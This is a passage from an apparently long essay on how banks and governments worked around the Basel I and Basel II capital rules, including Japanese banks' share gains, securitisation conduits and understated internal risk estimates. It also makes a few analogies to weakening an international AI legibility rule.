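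The argument was weaker than it looked because the high ratings were poor evidence that the banks could absorb losses by themselves. A rating measures the chance that lenders will be repaid, and the rating agencies acknowledged that the Japanese state's backing was one reason for the high grades.

Japan asked to count 70% of its banks' unrealised gains on shares as capital, and settled for 45% at a meeting with the Americans and the British in London that September. The banks had already softened their position in August, because share prices were rising so fast that a smaller percentage would be enough. In the final text of 1988, the Basel Committee justified the 55% discount by citing the volatility of share prices and the tax a bank would owe if it sold. But Tamura reports that the tax took 50 to 60% of a realised gain, which left almost none of the discount to cover a fall in prices.

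Suppose a bank has $500 million of risk-weighted assets, so it needs $40 million of capital. It has $24 million of core capital. It still lists shares it bought years ago at the $10 million it paid for them, so its risk-weighted assets stay the same when the market rises.

| Market value of the shares ($m) | Unrealised gain or loss ($m) | Effect on capital ($m) | Total capital ($m) | Capital ratio |
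|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +40 | +18 | 42 | 8.4% |
| 25 | +15 | +6.75 | 30.75 | 6.2% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 4.8% |
| 5 | −5 | −5 | 19 | 3.8% |

When the shares a bank held rose in price, each dollar of gain added 45 cents of supplementary capital. At the 8% requirement, that supported $5.63 of new company loans, provided that supplementary capital did not exceed core capital. When the shares fell, the bank lost the same 45 cents per dollar until they reached their purchase price. Below that price, the accounting rule of the time required the bank to deduct the whole loss from core capital.

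The fall from the first row to the second roughly matches what happened in Tokyo. The Nikkei index of share prices stood just under 40,000 at the end of 1989 and spent much of the early 1990s around 19,000. After such a fall, the bank in the table would have to find $9.25 million of capital or give up about $116 million of company loans. It could also borrow the $9.25 million, because the accord let a bank count subordinated debt, which it repays only after its depositors and other lenders, as capital, up to half the amount of its core capital.

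Japanese banks depended heavily on the gains, which made up 93% of their supplementary capital in 1988, 70% in 1990 and 40% in 1992, according to a 1999 working paper from the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision. Tamura reproduces July 1991 estimates by the investment bank Salomon Brothers that the average city bank would have a ratio of 8.39% with the Nikkei at 24,500 and 7.40% at 18,500. The average bank needed an index of about 22,000 to pass.

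The banks responded much as the example suggests. Ito and Sasaki (2002), in *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior*, found that between 1990 and 1993 banks with lower capital ratios tended to issue more subordinated debt and lend less. *The Effect of the Basel Accord on Bank Lending in Japan*, which uses balance sheets from 1982 to 1999, found that the 8% rule made international banks' loan growth depend more on their capital. So the rule clearly had some effect on banks' behavior, which the 1986 guidance never did.

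The rule's share of the fall in lending is harder to measure, because a weak economy also reduces demand for loans. Peek and Rosengren (1996), in *The International Transmission of Financial Shocks*, avoided part of this problem by studying Japanese banks' lending in the United States, where a fall in Tokyo share prices should not by itself make firms want to borrow less. They traced the fall in share prices through the banks' capital to borrowers there. According to the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, Japanese banks also cut their international business by 10% in 1993 and 18% in 1994. American bankers had wanted their Japanese rivals to retreat, and by then they were retreating, but none of the negotiators in 1987 had planned for it to happen this way.

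### Who gained

Oatley and Nabors argue that the accord moved income from Japanese banks to American ones. If investors had expected this, Japanese bank shares should have fallen on news of the negotiations and American bank shares should have risen.

*Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (Wagster, 1996) tested this with 57 banks from seven countries and 18 announcements between January 1987 and July 1988. For each announcement, it compared how much a bank's shares moved with how much they would normally have moved given the change in the market. If a bank's shares usually match the market, and they rise 3% on a day when the market rises 1%, the extra 2% may be a response to the news. Over all 18 announcements, these extra returns added up to a gain of 31.63% for shareholders of Japanese banks. The overall effect on banks in the other six countries was not statistically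 significant.

Wagster had reached a different result in a 1991 study with Cooper and Kolari. They looked at 12 announcements and 27 banks in four countries, and found losses for American, British and Canadian banks and no clear result for Japanese ones. The later study deserves more weight because it has more banks, more announcements and a better statistical model. But the two disagree enough that the exact figure of 31.63% deserves little confidence. Neither study provides evidence of a transfer to American banks.

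Wagster argues that investors saw the accord as official approval of the market share Japanese banks had already won, at a time when foreign politicians were growing hostile. That fits the payoffs in the previous section, where Japan gets 5 if it stays lax and foreign markets stay open, 1 if it stays lax and they close, and 3 if it joins. Investors who thought closure more likely than not would have welcomed the accord, even though Japan would have done better if everyone had left it alone. So Oatley and Nabors could be right that pressure made Japan worse off than before, and Wagster could also be right that the accord itself was good news. The first announcement he studies is the joint proposal of January 1987, and by then share prices already reflected any earlier fear of exclusion.

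There is decent evidence that some American officials aimed the accord at Japan. Gerald Corrigan of the New York Fed told Congress in 1987 that he put the most emphasis on bringing Japanese capital standards closer to international ones. But Japan then helped write the terms. Tamura found that both the ministry and the banks regarded the result in 1988 as a success. Tamura also found that the banks raised about 10 trillion yen between 1987 and 1989 by selling shares and similar securities, which they could do cheaply because the market was booming. An officer of Dai-Ichi Kangyo Bank planned to advertise the bank's capital ratio once it was well above 8%. Popular writers in Japan began to compare the accord to the Battle of Midway only after the market crashed.

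The accord left some choices to each country, which could also have tilted the result. For example, the ministry told Japanese banks to deduct their holdings in one another only if the banks had deliberately arranged them to inflate capital, and it applied that test leniently. Wagster, Kolari and Cooper (1996) found in *Market Reaction to National Discretion in Implementing the Basle Accord* that announcements of such choices moved bank share prices but did not systematically favour any one country's banks.

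### Whether equal ratios make competition equal

The dispute over what the accord could do for competition began almost as soon as governments had signed up. At a conference near Chicago in 1989, Feldberg, who worked at the New York Fed but gave his own view, defended the accord in *The supervisory implications of financial globalization*. He made the familiar argument that supervisors who acted alone could have put their banks at a severe disadvantage and driven business offshore. Grant Reuber, a retired Canadian banker, thought the accord had levelled the playing field "somewhat".

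Edward Kane, an economist at Ohio State University, told the same conference that the accord would not do this. It measured capital mostly at book value, the figure in a bank's accounts, while lenders look at market value. In 1987 and 1988 the market value of large Japanese banks reached more than 8.5 times their book value. At that multiple, a bank with book capital of 3% of its assets would have shares worth about 25% of its assets. Lenders already thought such a bank very safe, so a higher ratio in its accounts would not change what it paid to borrow.

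Kane thought Japanese banks' real advantage came from their home market. Japan had many savers, its rules kept deposit rates low, and foreign banks held only about 3% of its deposits, while Japanese banks held over 10% of American deposits. He thought Western regulators were acting like a cartel, using an agreement about Japan to delay fixing their own deposit insurance. His explanation of why Japanese banks could borrow cheaply is persuasive, but his confidence in their strength proved misplaced because it depended on share prices that halved soon afterwards.

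Shareholders' money was also cheaper in Japan. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision reports estimates by Zimmer and McCauley that, between 1984 and 1990, shareholders required an after-inflation return of 12.0% from American banks and 3.2% from Japanese ones. If each bank backs a $100 company loan with $8 of shareholders' money, the American bank has to earn 96 cents for its shareholders and the Japanese bank 26 cents, a gap of 70 cents. At roughly the ratios they started with, 6% for the American bank and 3% for the Japanese one, the gap is 62 cents, so moving both to 8% widens it slightly. This calculation assumes that shareholders supply all the capital and want the same return however much of it there is, which Admati and colleagues would dispute, and estimates of this kind vary a great deal. Still, it shows that the same capital ratio can cost two banks very different amounts.

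*In Search of a Level Playing Field* (Scott and Iwahara, 1995) compared the United States and Japan and similarly concluded that the accord had not significantly levelled the field between them. It attributed this to continuing differences in how the two countries rescued banks, in their accounting and tax rules, and in their approach to regulation.

A common minimum does seem to weaken some of these differences, because a generous government's promise of a rescue is worth less to a bank with more capital, but it affects only banks near the minimum. The accord was better at raising the lowest capital ratios than at making ratios equal across countries. The standard deviation of average ratios across the main banking countries halved from 1.6 percentage points in 1988 to 0.8 in 1992, when the accord took full effect, but was back at 1.6 in 1996. The lowest national average meanwhile rose from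 6.8% to 9.2%.

### Meeting the ratio on paper

A capital ratio also depends on what a bank admits about its loans. When a bank expects a borrower to default, it should set money aside, and this provision reduces its capital. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of $500 million, core capital of $21 million and supplementary capital of $21 million. It expects to lose $10 million on loans to property companies, but until it admits this, it reports a ratio of 8.4%. Once it does, core capital falls to $11 million and risk-weighted assets fall to $490 million. Supplementary capital cannot exceed core capital, so only $11 million of it counts, and the ratio drops to 4.5%.

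Several large Japanese banks were in this position. In March 1997, for example, the Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan reported a total capital ratio of 9.22% and a core ratio of 4.61%, exactly half. Each yen of loss it admitted would therefore have reduced its counted capital by two yen.

The Ministry of Finance did not press banks to admit their losses. Yoshimasa Nishimura, who ran its banking bureau from 1994 to 1996, later acknowledged that the ministry had hoped growth would return and rescue both the banks and their borrowers. Tamura adds that parliament paid little attention to bank supervision unless something went visibly wrong, so an honest count of bad loans would have led politicians to intervene and the ministry to lose its independence. As late as September 2000, banks disclosed bad loans of 32.1 trillion yen, while a broader official measure of doubtful lending came to 65.5 trillion.

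After several large financial firms failed in November 1997, politicians intervened to keep banks lending, not to seek stricter rules. Small businesses and builders, whose support the ruling party relied on, were losing their credit. From March 1998 the government let banks value shares they held at the purchase price even when the market price was lower, so that losses on them no longer reduced core capital. Of the 19 largest banks, 16 switched to this method, and four city banks met the capital standard only because of the change.

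| Bank, March 1998 | Ratio under the old accounting rule | Ratio under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Asahi | 7.44% | 9.39% |
| Dai-Ichi Kangyo | 7.51% | 9.09% |
| Fuji | 7.29% | 9.41% |
| Sakura | 7.62% | 9.13% |

The government also let banks count 45% of their gains on land. Allen and Chakraborty (2007), in *Revisiting the Level Playing Field*, treat this as a departure from the international rule, but the text of the accord is less clear. In 1988 the Basel Committee had rejected hidden gains on bank premises but accepted gains that a bank formally wrote into its balance sheet.

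The accord fixed the ratio at 8% but left accounting to each country, so a government could raise its banks' reported ratios by changing its accounting rules. The Committee warned in the text that capital ratios could mislead if judged in isolation, and it promised to work towards common policies on provisions. Ten years later Japan had a capital law and its banks reported ratios above 8%, but Tamura calls what Japan did "hidden defection". A legibility rule for AI could be weakened in the same way if states agreed that humans must be able to follow an AI's plan, but each state decided for itself what that meant.

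The case against Japan needs some qualification. Tamura does not think the banks captured their regulators. The banks were wary of public help because it came with pressure to lend to weak firms. Daiwa Bank and four of the seven trust banks gave up international business and moved to a domestic minimum of 4% rather than pretend to meet the international standard. In June 1998 the authorities also tightened the rule on banks' holdings in one another, even as they loosened other rules.

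Other governments did little to enforce the accord. In 1998 the United States and its partners pressed Japan to put public money into its banks because they feared a Japanese collapse would spread. The possibility of losing access to New York and London had helped bring Japan into the accord, but it was of little use by then, because shutting out weak Japanese banks would probably have caused the collapse the Americans wanted to prevent. Rating agencies, however, kept downgrading the banks.

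The Long-Term Credit Bank reported a capital ratio of 10.32% in March 1998, among the highest of the large banks, and failed that October. Japan later fixed some of the measurements, and from September 2001 banks had to value the shares they held at market prices. But in October 2002 a new minister for financial services, Heizo Takenaka, admitted that the banks were in much worse shape than his predecessor had claimed. At the time, about half of the big banks' core capital was expected tax savings, which a bank can use only if it makes a profit.

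## How banks worked around the fixed risk weights of Basel I

Japan's government propped up its banks' capital ratios by changing what counted as capital. Banks elsewhere mostly worked on the ratio's denominator, risk-weighted assets, which they could do without any government relaxing a rule. An ordinary loan to a company had a weight of 100% whether the company was financially sound or close to failing.

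Suppose a bank estimates that it needs $2 of capital to get through a bad year on a $100 loan to a strong company, and $12 on the same loan to a weak one. Basel I requires $8 for either, which is $6 more than the bank thinks it needs for the strong company and $4 less than it thinks it needs for the weak one. The weak company also pays more interest, so the bank gains by selling its loans to strong companies and lending more to weak ones. If it starts with equal amounts of each, it needs $7 of capital per $100 of loans by its own estimate. Once it has only weak borrowers, it needs $12, but its reported capital ratio is still 8%.

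*Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review of the accord's first decade for the Basel Committee, calls this cherry-picking and describes it as the oldest form of regulatory arbitrage. It is hard to tell how much banks did it, because outsiders cannot see how risky the loans within one weight are. The review cites a study by Furlong that used share prices to estimate the riskiness of assets at 98 large American banking groups. That risk doubled after the United States introduced minimum ratios in 1981, but it rose just as much at banks that already had plenty of capital. The review found no reliable evidence either way.

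### Selling the loans and keeping the risk

The evidence for a second method, securitisation, is much better. A bank sells a pool of loans to a legally separate company, often called a special purpose vehicle, which pays for them by selling securities to investors. If the investors took on the losses, the bank would deserve a lower capital requirement. But a bank could promise to cover the first losses itself and still get most of the reduction.

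David Jones, a Federal Reserve economist in the review's working group, wrote *Emerging problems with the Basle Capital Accord* (2000) about this kind of arbitrage. The group's account, which follows the American version of the rules, shows how a bank could reduce its capital requirement in stages. A bank with $100 million of good company loans needed $8 million of capital if it kept them. If it sold them and promised to cover the first $4 million of losses, it needed only $4 million, because the rules required a dollar of capital for each dollar promised. Losses on good loans rarely exceeded $4 million, so the bank still had nearly all the risk. Jackson and colleagues report that a promise to cover losses of less than 4% of the loans could be enough for the securities sold to investors to get a sound credit rating.

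The bank could reduce its capital requirement further by having the vehicle make the loans in the first place. Because the bank had never owned the loans, the rules treated its promise as an ordinary guarantee of $4 million and required 8% of that, or $320,000. Some contracts replaced the guarantee with a clause that repaid investors early if the loans began to go bad, and in some cases the bank then needed no capital at all.

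Other boundaries in the rules gave banks a reason to relabel their business. After a 1997 amendment, a three-month loan to a first-rate company required $8 of capital per $100, but the same company's three-month commercial paper, a tradable IOU, could require as little as 25 cents if the bank kept it in its trading account. A loan to a bank outside the OECD group had a risk weight of 100% if it ran for 13 months, but 20% if it ran for 11. Short-term loans did make up a larger share of lending to countries outside the group than to equally rated countries inside it. The Cato Institute's *International Banking Regulation* argues that the accord contributed to the Asian crisis of 1997–98 by encouraging short-term interbank loans. That is plausible, since short-term lenders can leave quickly, but lenders who are nervous about a country also prefer short loans, whatever the risk weight.

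Federal Reserve staff estimated that by March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had more than $200 billion of securitised assets outstanding, excluding mortgages, equal on average to about a quarter of their loans. That total doesn't measure arbitrage alone, because banks also securitise to borrow more cheaply or from a wider range of investors. Not all the arbitrage was harmful in itself. A requirement of $8 of capital against a loan that needs $2 is excessive, and a bank that escapes it may be able to keep lending to strong companies. The damage comes when the bank still holds only 8% against the riskier loans it has left.

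### A credit line in place of a loan

A bank could also support a vehicle with a credit line, a promise to lend to it on demand. The accord's third annex lists conversion factors, which turn such promises into an equivalent amount of lending. The table applies them to a vehicle that owns $100 million of company loans.

| What the bank provides | Conversion factor | Equivalent lending ($m) | Capital needed ($m) |
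|---|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves, on its balance sheet | none | 100 | 8 |
| A guarantee of the vehicle's debts | 100% | 100 | 8 |
| A credit line of more than one year | 50% | 50 | 4 |
| A credit line of up to one year | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The Basel Committee justified the zero by saying that short commitments generally carry little risk. But a bank can indefinitely renew a credit line that lasts just under a year. The zero also applies only if the supervisor accepts that the line is a commitment to lend and not a guarantee under another name. In principle, a credit line helps a vehicle that has sound assets but cannot find buyers for its paper, while a guarantee also covers bad assets.

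The hypothetical bank, with $500 million of risk-weighted assets and $40 million of capital, sells $100 million of company loans to a vehicle, supports the vehicle with a short credit line, and uses the cash to make $100 million of new company loans. Its capital ratio is still 8%. Then the vehicle's loans lose a tenth of their value and investors stop buying its debt. If the credit line obliges the bank to pay the investors in full, the bank spends $100 million and gets loans worth $90 million. Its capital falls to $30 million, its risk-weighted assets rise to $590 million, and its ratio drops to 5.1%. To return to 8%, it needs another $17.2 million of capital when investors already doubt its loans.

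### The commercial-paper vehicles of 2007

This happened on a very large scale in August 2007. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) studied conduits, vehicles that bought assets lasting three to five years and paid for them with commercial paper lasting 30 days or less. It used rating reports on 938 conduits from 2001 to 2009, records of American paper sales, and the accounts of 126 large American and European banks. Between January 2004 and July 2007, the paper outstanding grew from $650 billion to $1.3 trillion, more than the $940 billion of US Treasury bills. Commercial banks sponsored about three quarters of it. Citigroup's conduits had $93 billion of paper outstanding against the bank's $91 billion of core capital, and ABN Amro's had $69 billion against $31 billion.

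The banks backed most of the commercial paper with what they called liquidity guarantees. These did not oblige a bank to pay if the conduit's assets were in default, so regulators treated them as covering no credit risk. But the contracts defined default by slow-moving measures, such as a downgrade below investment grade or a set share of overdue loans. Half the outstanding paper matured within 28 days, so investors who heard bad news could stop renewing it and collect from the bank long before the assets officially defaulted.

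American regulators had a chance to close this gap after the 2001 failure of Enron, an energy company that had hidden debt in similar vehicles. Accounting standard-setters moved to put conduits on the sponsoring banks' balance sheets, and the conduit market stopped growing. But in July 2004 the banking agencies decided to keep conduit assets out of risk-weighted assets. They set a conversion factor of 10% for liquidity guarantees, so a guarantee on $100 million of company loans required $800,000 of capital instead of $8 million. The conduit market then resumed growing. American banks also faced a separate minimum for capital relative to total assets, but they could avoid it by selling an outside investor a note that covered the conduit's expected loss. These notes came to about 0.1% of conduit assets.

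Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but Acharya and colleagues also compared individual banks. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets had more liquidity-guaranteed paper. A bank whose ratio was one standard deviation higher had about 40% less of this paper than the average. Credit guarantees, which protected investors in much the same way but saved the bank no capital, showed no such pattern. This contrast is less decisive than it looks, because credit-guaranteed paper averaged under 2% of the banks' equity, which left little variation to explain. Still, the bank comparison, the 2004 decision and the absence of conduits in Spain and Portugal together make a strong case that saving capital was a main reason for the conduits.

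On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held American mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's main rate. By December investors had cut their holdings of conduit paper to $833 billion. Investors with a liquidity guarantee were all repaid in full, and only 2.5% of all the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. The banks took most of the losses, which Acharya and colleagues put at $68 billion to $204 billion by assuming that the assets lost 5 to 15% of their value. The full 8% capital requirement would have covered the low estimate but not the high one. So the loophole, which left banks with almost no capital set aside for either case, does not account for the whole shortfall.

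### Zero for governments

Banks could exploit the accord's largest gap without complex legal structures. The accord gave the bonds of any OECD government a risk weight of zero, so a bank could buy them entirely with borrowed money. If a bank bought $200 million of bonds that earned half a percentage point more than it paid to borrow, it would make $1 million a year without holding any capital against them. To earn the same margin on a $200 million loan to even the safest company, it would need $16 million of capital.

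*How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* recounts that, before Basel I, a European Community committee had designed a ratio for monitoring banks that gave a zero weight to assets guaranteed by member governments and a list of others. The Community's members were committed to treating one another's governments alike, and the Basel Committee called this commitment the most important argument for favouring a whole group of countries rather than only each bank's home government.

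A government that borrows in a currency it can print has a reasonable case for a very low risk weight. The case is much weaker for members of the euro, since none of them can print euros on its own. Acharya and colleagues note that when several of these countries ran into trouble from 2009, the banks' exposure showed up in the ratio of equity to total assets but not in the risk-weighted ratio.

The Committee's oversight body ordered a review of the treatment of government debt in January 2015. One idea considered, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Discusses Regulatory Treatment of Sovereign Exposures*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, was to end each country's freedom to set a preferential weight. In December 2017 the Basel Committee (2017) announced that it had finished the review without agreeing on any change. This is unsurprising, because central banks and supervisors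 write the standards, and a higher weight would make it more expensive for their own governments to borrow. States that wrote a legibility rule for AI would be similarly tempted to exempt the plans they wanted for themselves.

### Whether banks ended up with more capital

The obvious objection is that reported capital rose. The average ratio of large banks in the Group of Ten countries went from 9.3% of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Jackson and colleagues counted 96 cases, each covering one country's banks in one year, and capital grew in 92% of them. Capital and risk-weighted assets both grew in 73% of the cases, so banks did not raise their ratios mainly by shrinking.

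It is unclear whether the accord caused the rise. Researchers usually test this by checking whether banks near the minimum raise their ratios faster than others, which they do. One American study found that undercapitalised banks raised their ratios by 2 to 8 percentage points a year more than well-capitalised ones between 1991 and 1993. A British study of 94 banks found a difference of 0.44 points a quarter, and a Swiss study found a real but very small effect. However, lenders and shareholders also press weak banks to rebuild their capital, and no study had a comparable set of unregulated banks. After considering more than 130 papers, the working group concluded that none of them proved the requirements had raised capital.

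*What Caused the Bank Capital Build-up of the 1990s?* (Flannery and Rangan, 2004) attributes most of the build-up to market pressure. Flannery and Rangan followed the 100 largest American banking groups from 1986 to 2001 and measured equity at its stock-market value. It rose from 5.8% of assets in 1990 to 17.5% in 2001. Until about 1993, banks with riskier assets had no more equity than others, but after that they clearly did. Flannery and Rangan argue that laws passed in 1991 and 1993 made the government less likely to rescue a failed bank's large lenders, who therefore began to demand more protection from riskier banks. By 2001, the average group had 75% more regulatory capital than the minimum, which is difficult to explain if only the minimum mattered.

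The case that market pressure raised bank capital is good for the later 1990s but weaker for the earlier years. The capital ratio that the accord regulated rose from 9.4% in 1986 to 13.8% in 1994 and then levelled off, and the number of banks close to the minimum fell sharply after the interim standard took effect at the end of 1990. The 1991 law also set penalties for banks that missed their capital ratios, so some of the apparent market pressure may have been better-enforced regulation. The accord probably did raise capital at the weakest banks, and it gave investors a common figure for judging the rest. It is much harder to credit the accord with the large margins above the minimum that strong American banks built up later.

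A higher capital ratio is also weaker evidence of safety if risk-weighted assets understate the risk. Among the large banks that Acharya and colleagues studied, total assets were 1.8 times risk-weighted assets in 2000 and 2.2 times in 2006. At those multiples, the capital of a bank that reported a ratio of exactly 8% in both years would have fallen from 4.4% of total assets to 3.6%. Some of that change may reflect a move into safer assets, such as home mortgages, but investors could not tell how much from the risk-weighted ratio. By 2006 the Basel Committee had decided to address this by replacing many of the fixed weights with the banks' own estimates of risk.

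## What happened when banks were allowed to model their own risk

Banks could game the fixed weights of Basel I because they knew which of their loans were riskier than the weights implied. Regulators decided to use that knowledge by letting each bank's own risk estimates set its required capital, so that banks would hold more capital against riskier loans.

The Basel Committee first let banks model their own risk in trading. In 1996 it extended the accord to losses from changes in market prices, and let banks choose between a standard calculation and their own internal models. Large banks already used such models, and J.P. Morgan had published the design of its own in 1994. According to *Basel III C*, a Yale case study (McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick, 2014), the Committee did not want its rules to hinder the development of these models. A model usually gave a lower capital requirement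 than the standard calculation, which rewarded banks for building one, but a supervisor had to approve it before the bank could use it.

Basel II did the same for loans. A small bank could keep something close to the old weights, while a large one could apply to use its own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. This is reasonable as long as the estimates stay as good as they were before capital depended on them. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, warn of what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure gets worse once people have a reason to influence it. A bank that reported a lower chance of default would need less capital for the same loan.

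### From a default estimate to required capital

Basel II describes a loan's risk mainly with three estimates. The probability of default is the chance that the borrower fails to pay within the next year. The loss given default is the share of the debt that the bank would then lose. The exposure at default is how much the borrower would owe at default, which may be more than it owes today if it has an unused credit line. Multiplying the three gives the average yearly loss. If a company would owe $100 million at default, has a 0.38% chance of defaulting and would leave 45% of the debt unpaid, the average loss is $171,000 a year.

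A bank should cover average losses out of the interest it charges, so capital is for years that are much worse than average. The Committee's formula turns the bank's default estimate into a default rate for a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. In simplified form,

required capital = exposure × loss given default × (bad-year default rate − probability of default) × *m*,

where *m* adjusts for the length of the loan and for the Committee's overall calibration. The table applies the formula to the $100 million loan, with no collateral and the standard assumption that it runs for two and a half years.

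| | Estimate of 0.38% | Estimate of 0.49% |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the bad year | 8.3% | 9.7% |
| Adjustment *m* | 1.45 | 1.42 |
| Risk weight | 65% | 73% |
| Required capital ($m) | 5.19 | 5.85 |

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses these two estimates because 0.38% was the median in its German data, and 0.49% would be the correct median if the banks' figure was 22% too low. With the lower estimate, the bank needs $660,000 less capital for the same borrower. Basel I would have required $8 million in either case.

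The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small cut in the estimated probability of default saves the most capital on loans to them. Banks using the simpler version of the approach estimate only that probability and take the other figures from the rules, while banks using the advanced version estimate all the figures themselves.

### Defaults that the models did not predict

Germany's switch to Basel II in 2007 came close to a controlled experiment. Of the 1,603 banks that Behn and colleagues studied, only 45 applied to use models, but these were the largest and had made about half of the loans. These banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, over periods of up to five years, as supervisors approved each model. They also estimated default probabilities for the portfolios still awaiting approval, but those estimates did not yet affect their required capital.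 Behn and colleagues could therefore compare estimates that affected required capital with those that did not, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012.

Where the estimates determined capital, the banks predicted on average that 1.8% of loans would default within a year, and between 2.1% and 3.0% did. Where the estimates did not affect capital, the banks predicted 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted. Germany's recession in these years would explain some bad forecasts, but it should have made both sets less accurate.

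The forecasts were worst for the borrowers that the banks called safest.

| Bank's estimate of default probability | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured loans, from the estimates (€) | Capital from actual defaults (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

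If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. About 70% of that extra capital would have been for the first group. This is a rough figure because five years that include a recession are a short period for judging the true risk.

The banks may have moved a different kind of borrower to the new system first, so Behn and colleagues looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks, only one of which had moved its loan. Both banks estimated the chance that the same firm would default in the same year, but the estimate from the bank that had moved its loan, which determined its capital, was 22 to 29% lower.

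The banks with the lower estimates nevertheless charged these firms more interest. Among loans with interest data, the average rate was 8.8% where the bank's estimates determined capital and 7.9% where they did not. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew the loans were riskier than they had told their supervisors. This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the evidence from defaults, because the researchers had to infer the rates from repayment patterns and company accounts and could do so for only a small part of the sample. A difference between two banks' rates for the same firm may also reflect other loan terms or the firm's bargaining power.

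The problem was in the new lending. When an old loan moved to the new system, its reported default probability did not change significantly, so the banks do not seem to have marked down their existing estimates. But among loans whose estimates determined capital, defaults exceeded predictions by a wider margin for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Loan officers may have stopped recording discouraging impressions of a firm's managers or prospects, which no supervisor could have checked.

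The recorded estimates could also be too low without any bank having shaded them, though two findings count against this. Suppose a firm's true chance of default is 0.5%, and three banks honestly estimate it at 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7%. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and will probably win the business. The register then shows an estimate of 0.3%, and the average recorded estimate is too low. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, and say that their paper is not about outright fraud. But a bank that won business this way should have charged less than its rivals, and these banks charged more. Banks with less capital also reported lower probabilities for the same firm in the same year, which this explanation doesn't easily account for.

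Supervisors could miss errors this large because they checked hundreds of models one at a time and did not see the interest rates. Suppose a bank has 500 borrowers in the safest group and estimates their default probability at 0.06%, so it expects a default about once every three years. If the true rate is 0.53%, it should expect two or three a year. But if defaults are independent, there is still roughly a one in four chance that at most one borrower defaults in a given year, which would not look suspicious.

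The reform also shifted business towards large banks, because only they could afford to build and maintain the models. Behn and colleagues estimate that banks with models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the rest. The largest banks had a lower capital requirement than their smaller competitors on loans that were at least as risky.

### Identical portfolios, different answers

Banks can estimate the same risk differently without any of them cheating. The Basel Committee measured how much their estimates of trading risk varied by giving banks identical imaginary portfolios to run through their own models. In the second round, which McNamara and colleagues describe, 17 banks from nine jurisdictions assessed 42 portfolios. The capital requirement ranged from €8.6 million to €18.5 million for one of the two most diversified portfolios, and from €6.3 million to €19.7 million for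 the other. The first round used mostly simple products, but results for its most diversified portfolio still ranged from €13.4 million to €34.2 million.

So one bank might need two or three times as much capital as another for the same holdings, even though the accord was supposed to put banks on equal terms. Much of the variation came from ordinary modelling choices, such as how many years of past prices to use. The tests can't show whether banks were trying to reduce their capital requirements, because no bank owned the portfolios or saved any capital by reporting a low figure.

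The Committee thought some of this variation was healthy. If all banks modelled risk in the same way, it argued, they "could create additional financial instability", presumably because they would all try to sell the same assets at once. Banks also differ in experience and skill. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine large American banks' estimates for syndicated loans, which several banks fund together. The banks often disagreed about the probability of default, but only a few were consistently above or below the median. They differed more consistently on the loss given default. Some of that difference could be real, since some banks may be better than others at recovering money from failed borrowers.

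Lenders also seem to treat disagreement about default risk as a sign of real uncertainty. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues report in *Banking on Disagreement* that loans carry higher interest rates when banks' default estimates differ more, even after allowing for the risk of the borrower and the loan. They trace the disagreement to differences in banks' models, incentives and private information, so widely differing estimates are not in themselves evidence that banks are gaming the rules.

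However, Plosser and Santos found that banks with lower capital ratios tended to report lower default probabilities than other banks in the same loan, a pattern that honest disagreement should not produce. They used confidential reports in which 15 large banks gave their estimates for syndicated loans to 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. The difference in reported probability between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could be as large as one percentage point, which could change risk-weighted assets by a third for a typical loan.

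Plosser and Santos tested whether banks with little capital gave lower risk estimates only because they were bolder and saw less risk everywhere. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the link between capital and estimates remained. They also looked at the banks that had led each loan and helped set its interest rate. If a bold bank believed its low estimates, its rates should have followed them as closely as a cautious bank's rates followed its own. But the estimates of banks with little capital explained less of the variation in their rates. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reaches the same conclusion, that these banks' estimates were both lower and less informative.

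For loans, this is probably the best evidence on motive, because the banks were assessing the same borrower and their estimates differed in line with their need for capital. But some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital requirements, so they had less reason to skew the estimates.

The American and German results also differ on which borrowers' risk banks understated most. Behn and colleagues found the most understatement among the safest borrowers. They had expected this because, under the capital formula, a small cut in the risk estimate saves the most capital on those loans. Plosser and Santos found that banks with little capital understated risk most for riskier borrowers. They explain this with the same formula, because a risky loan needs a larger cut to save a given amount of capital. If the formula can explain both patterns, neither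 is a strong test of whether banks lowered their estimates to save capital.

### Weak banks and busy supervisors

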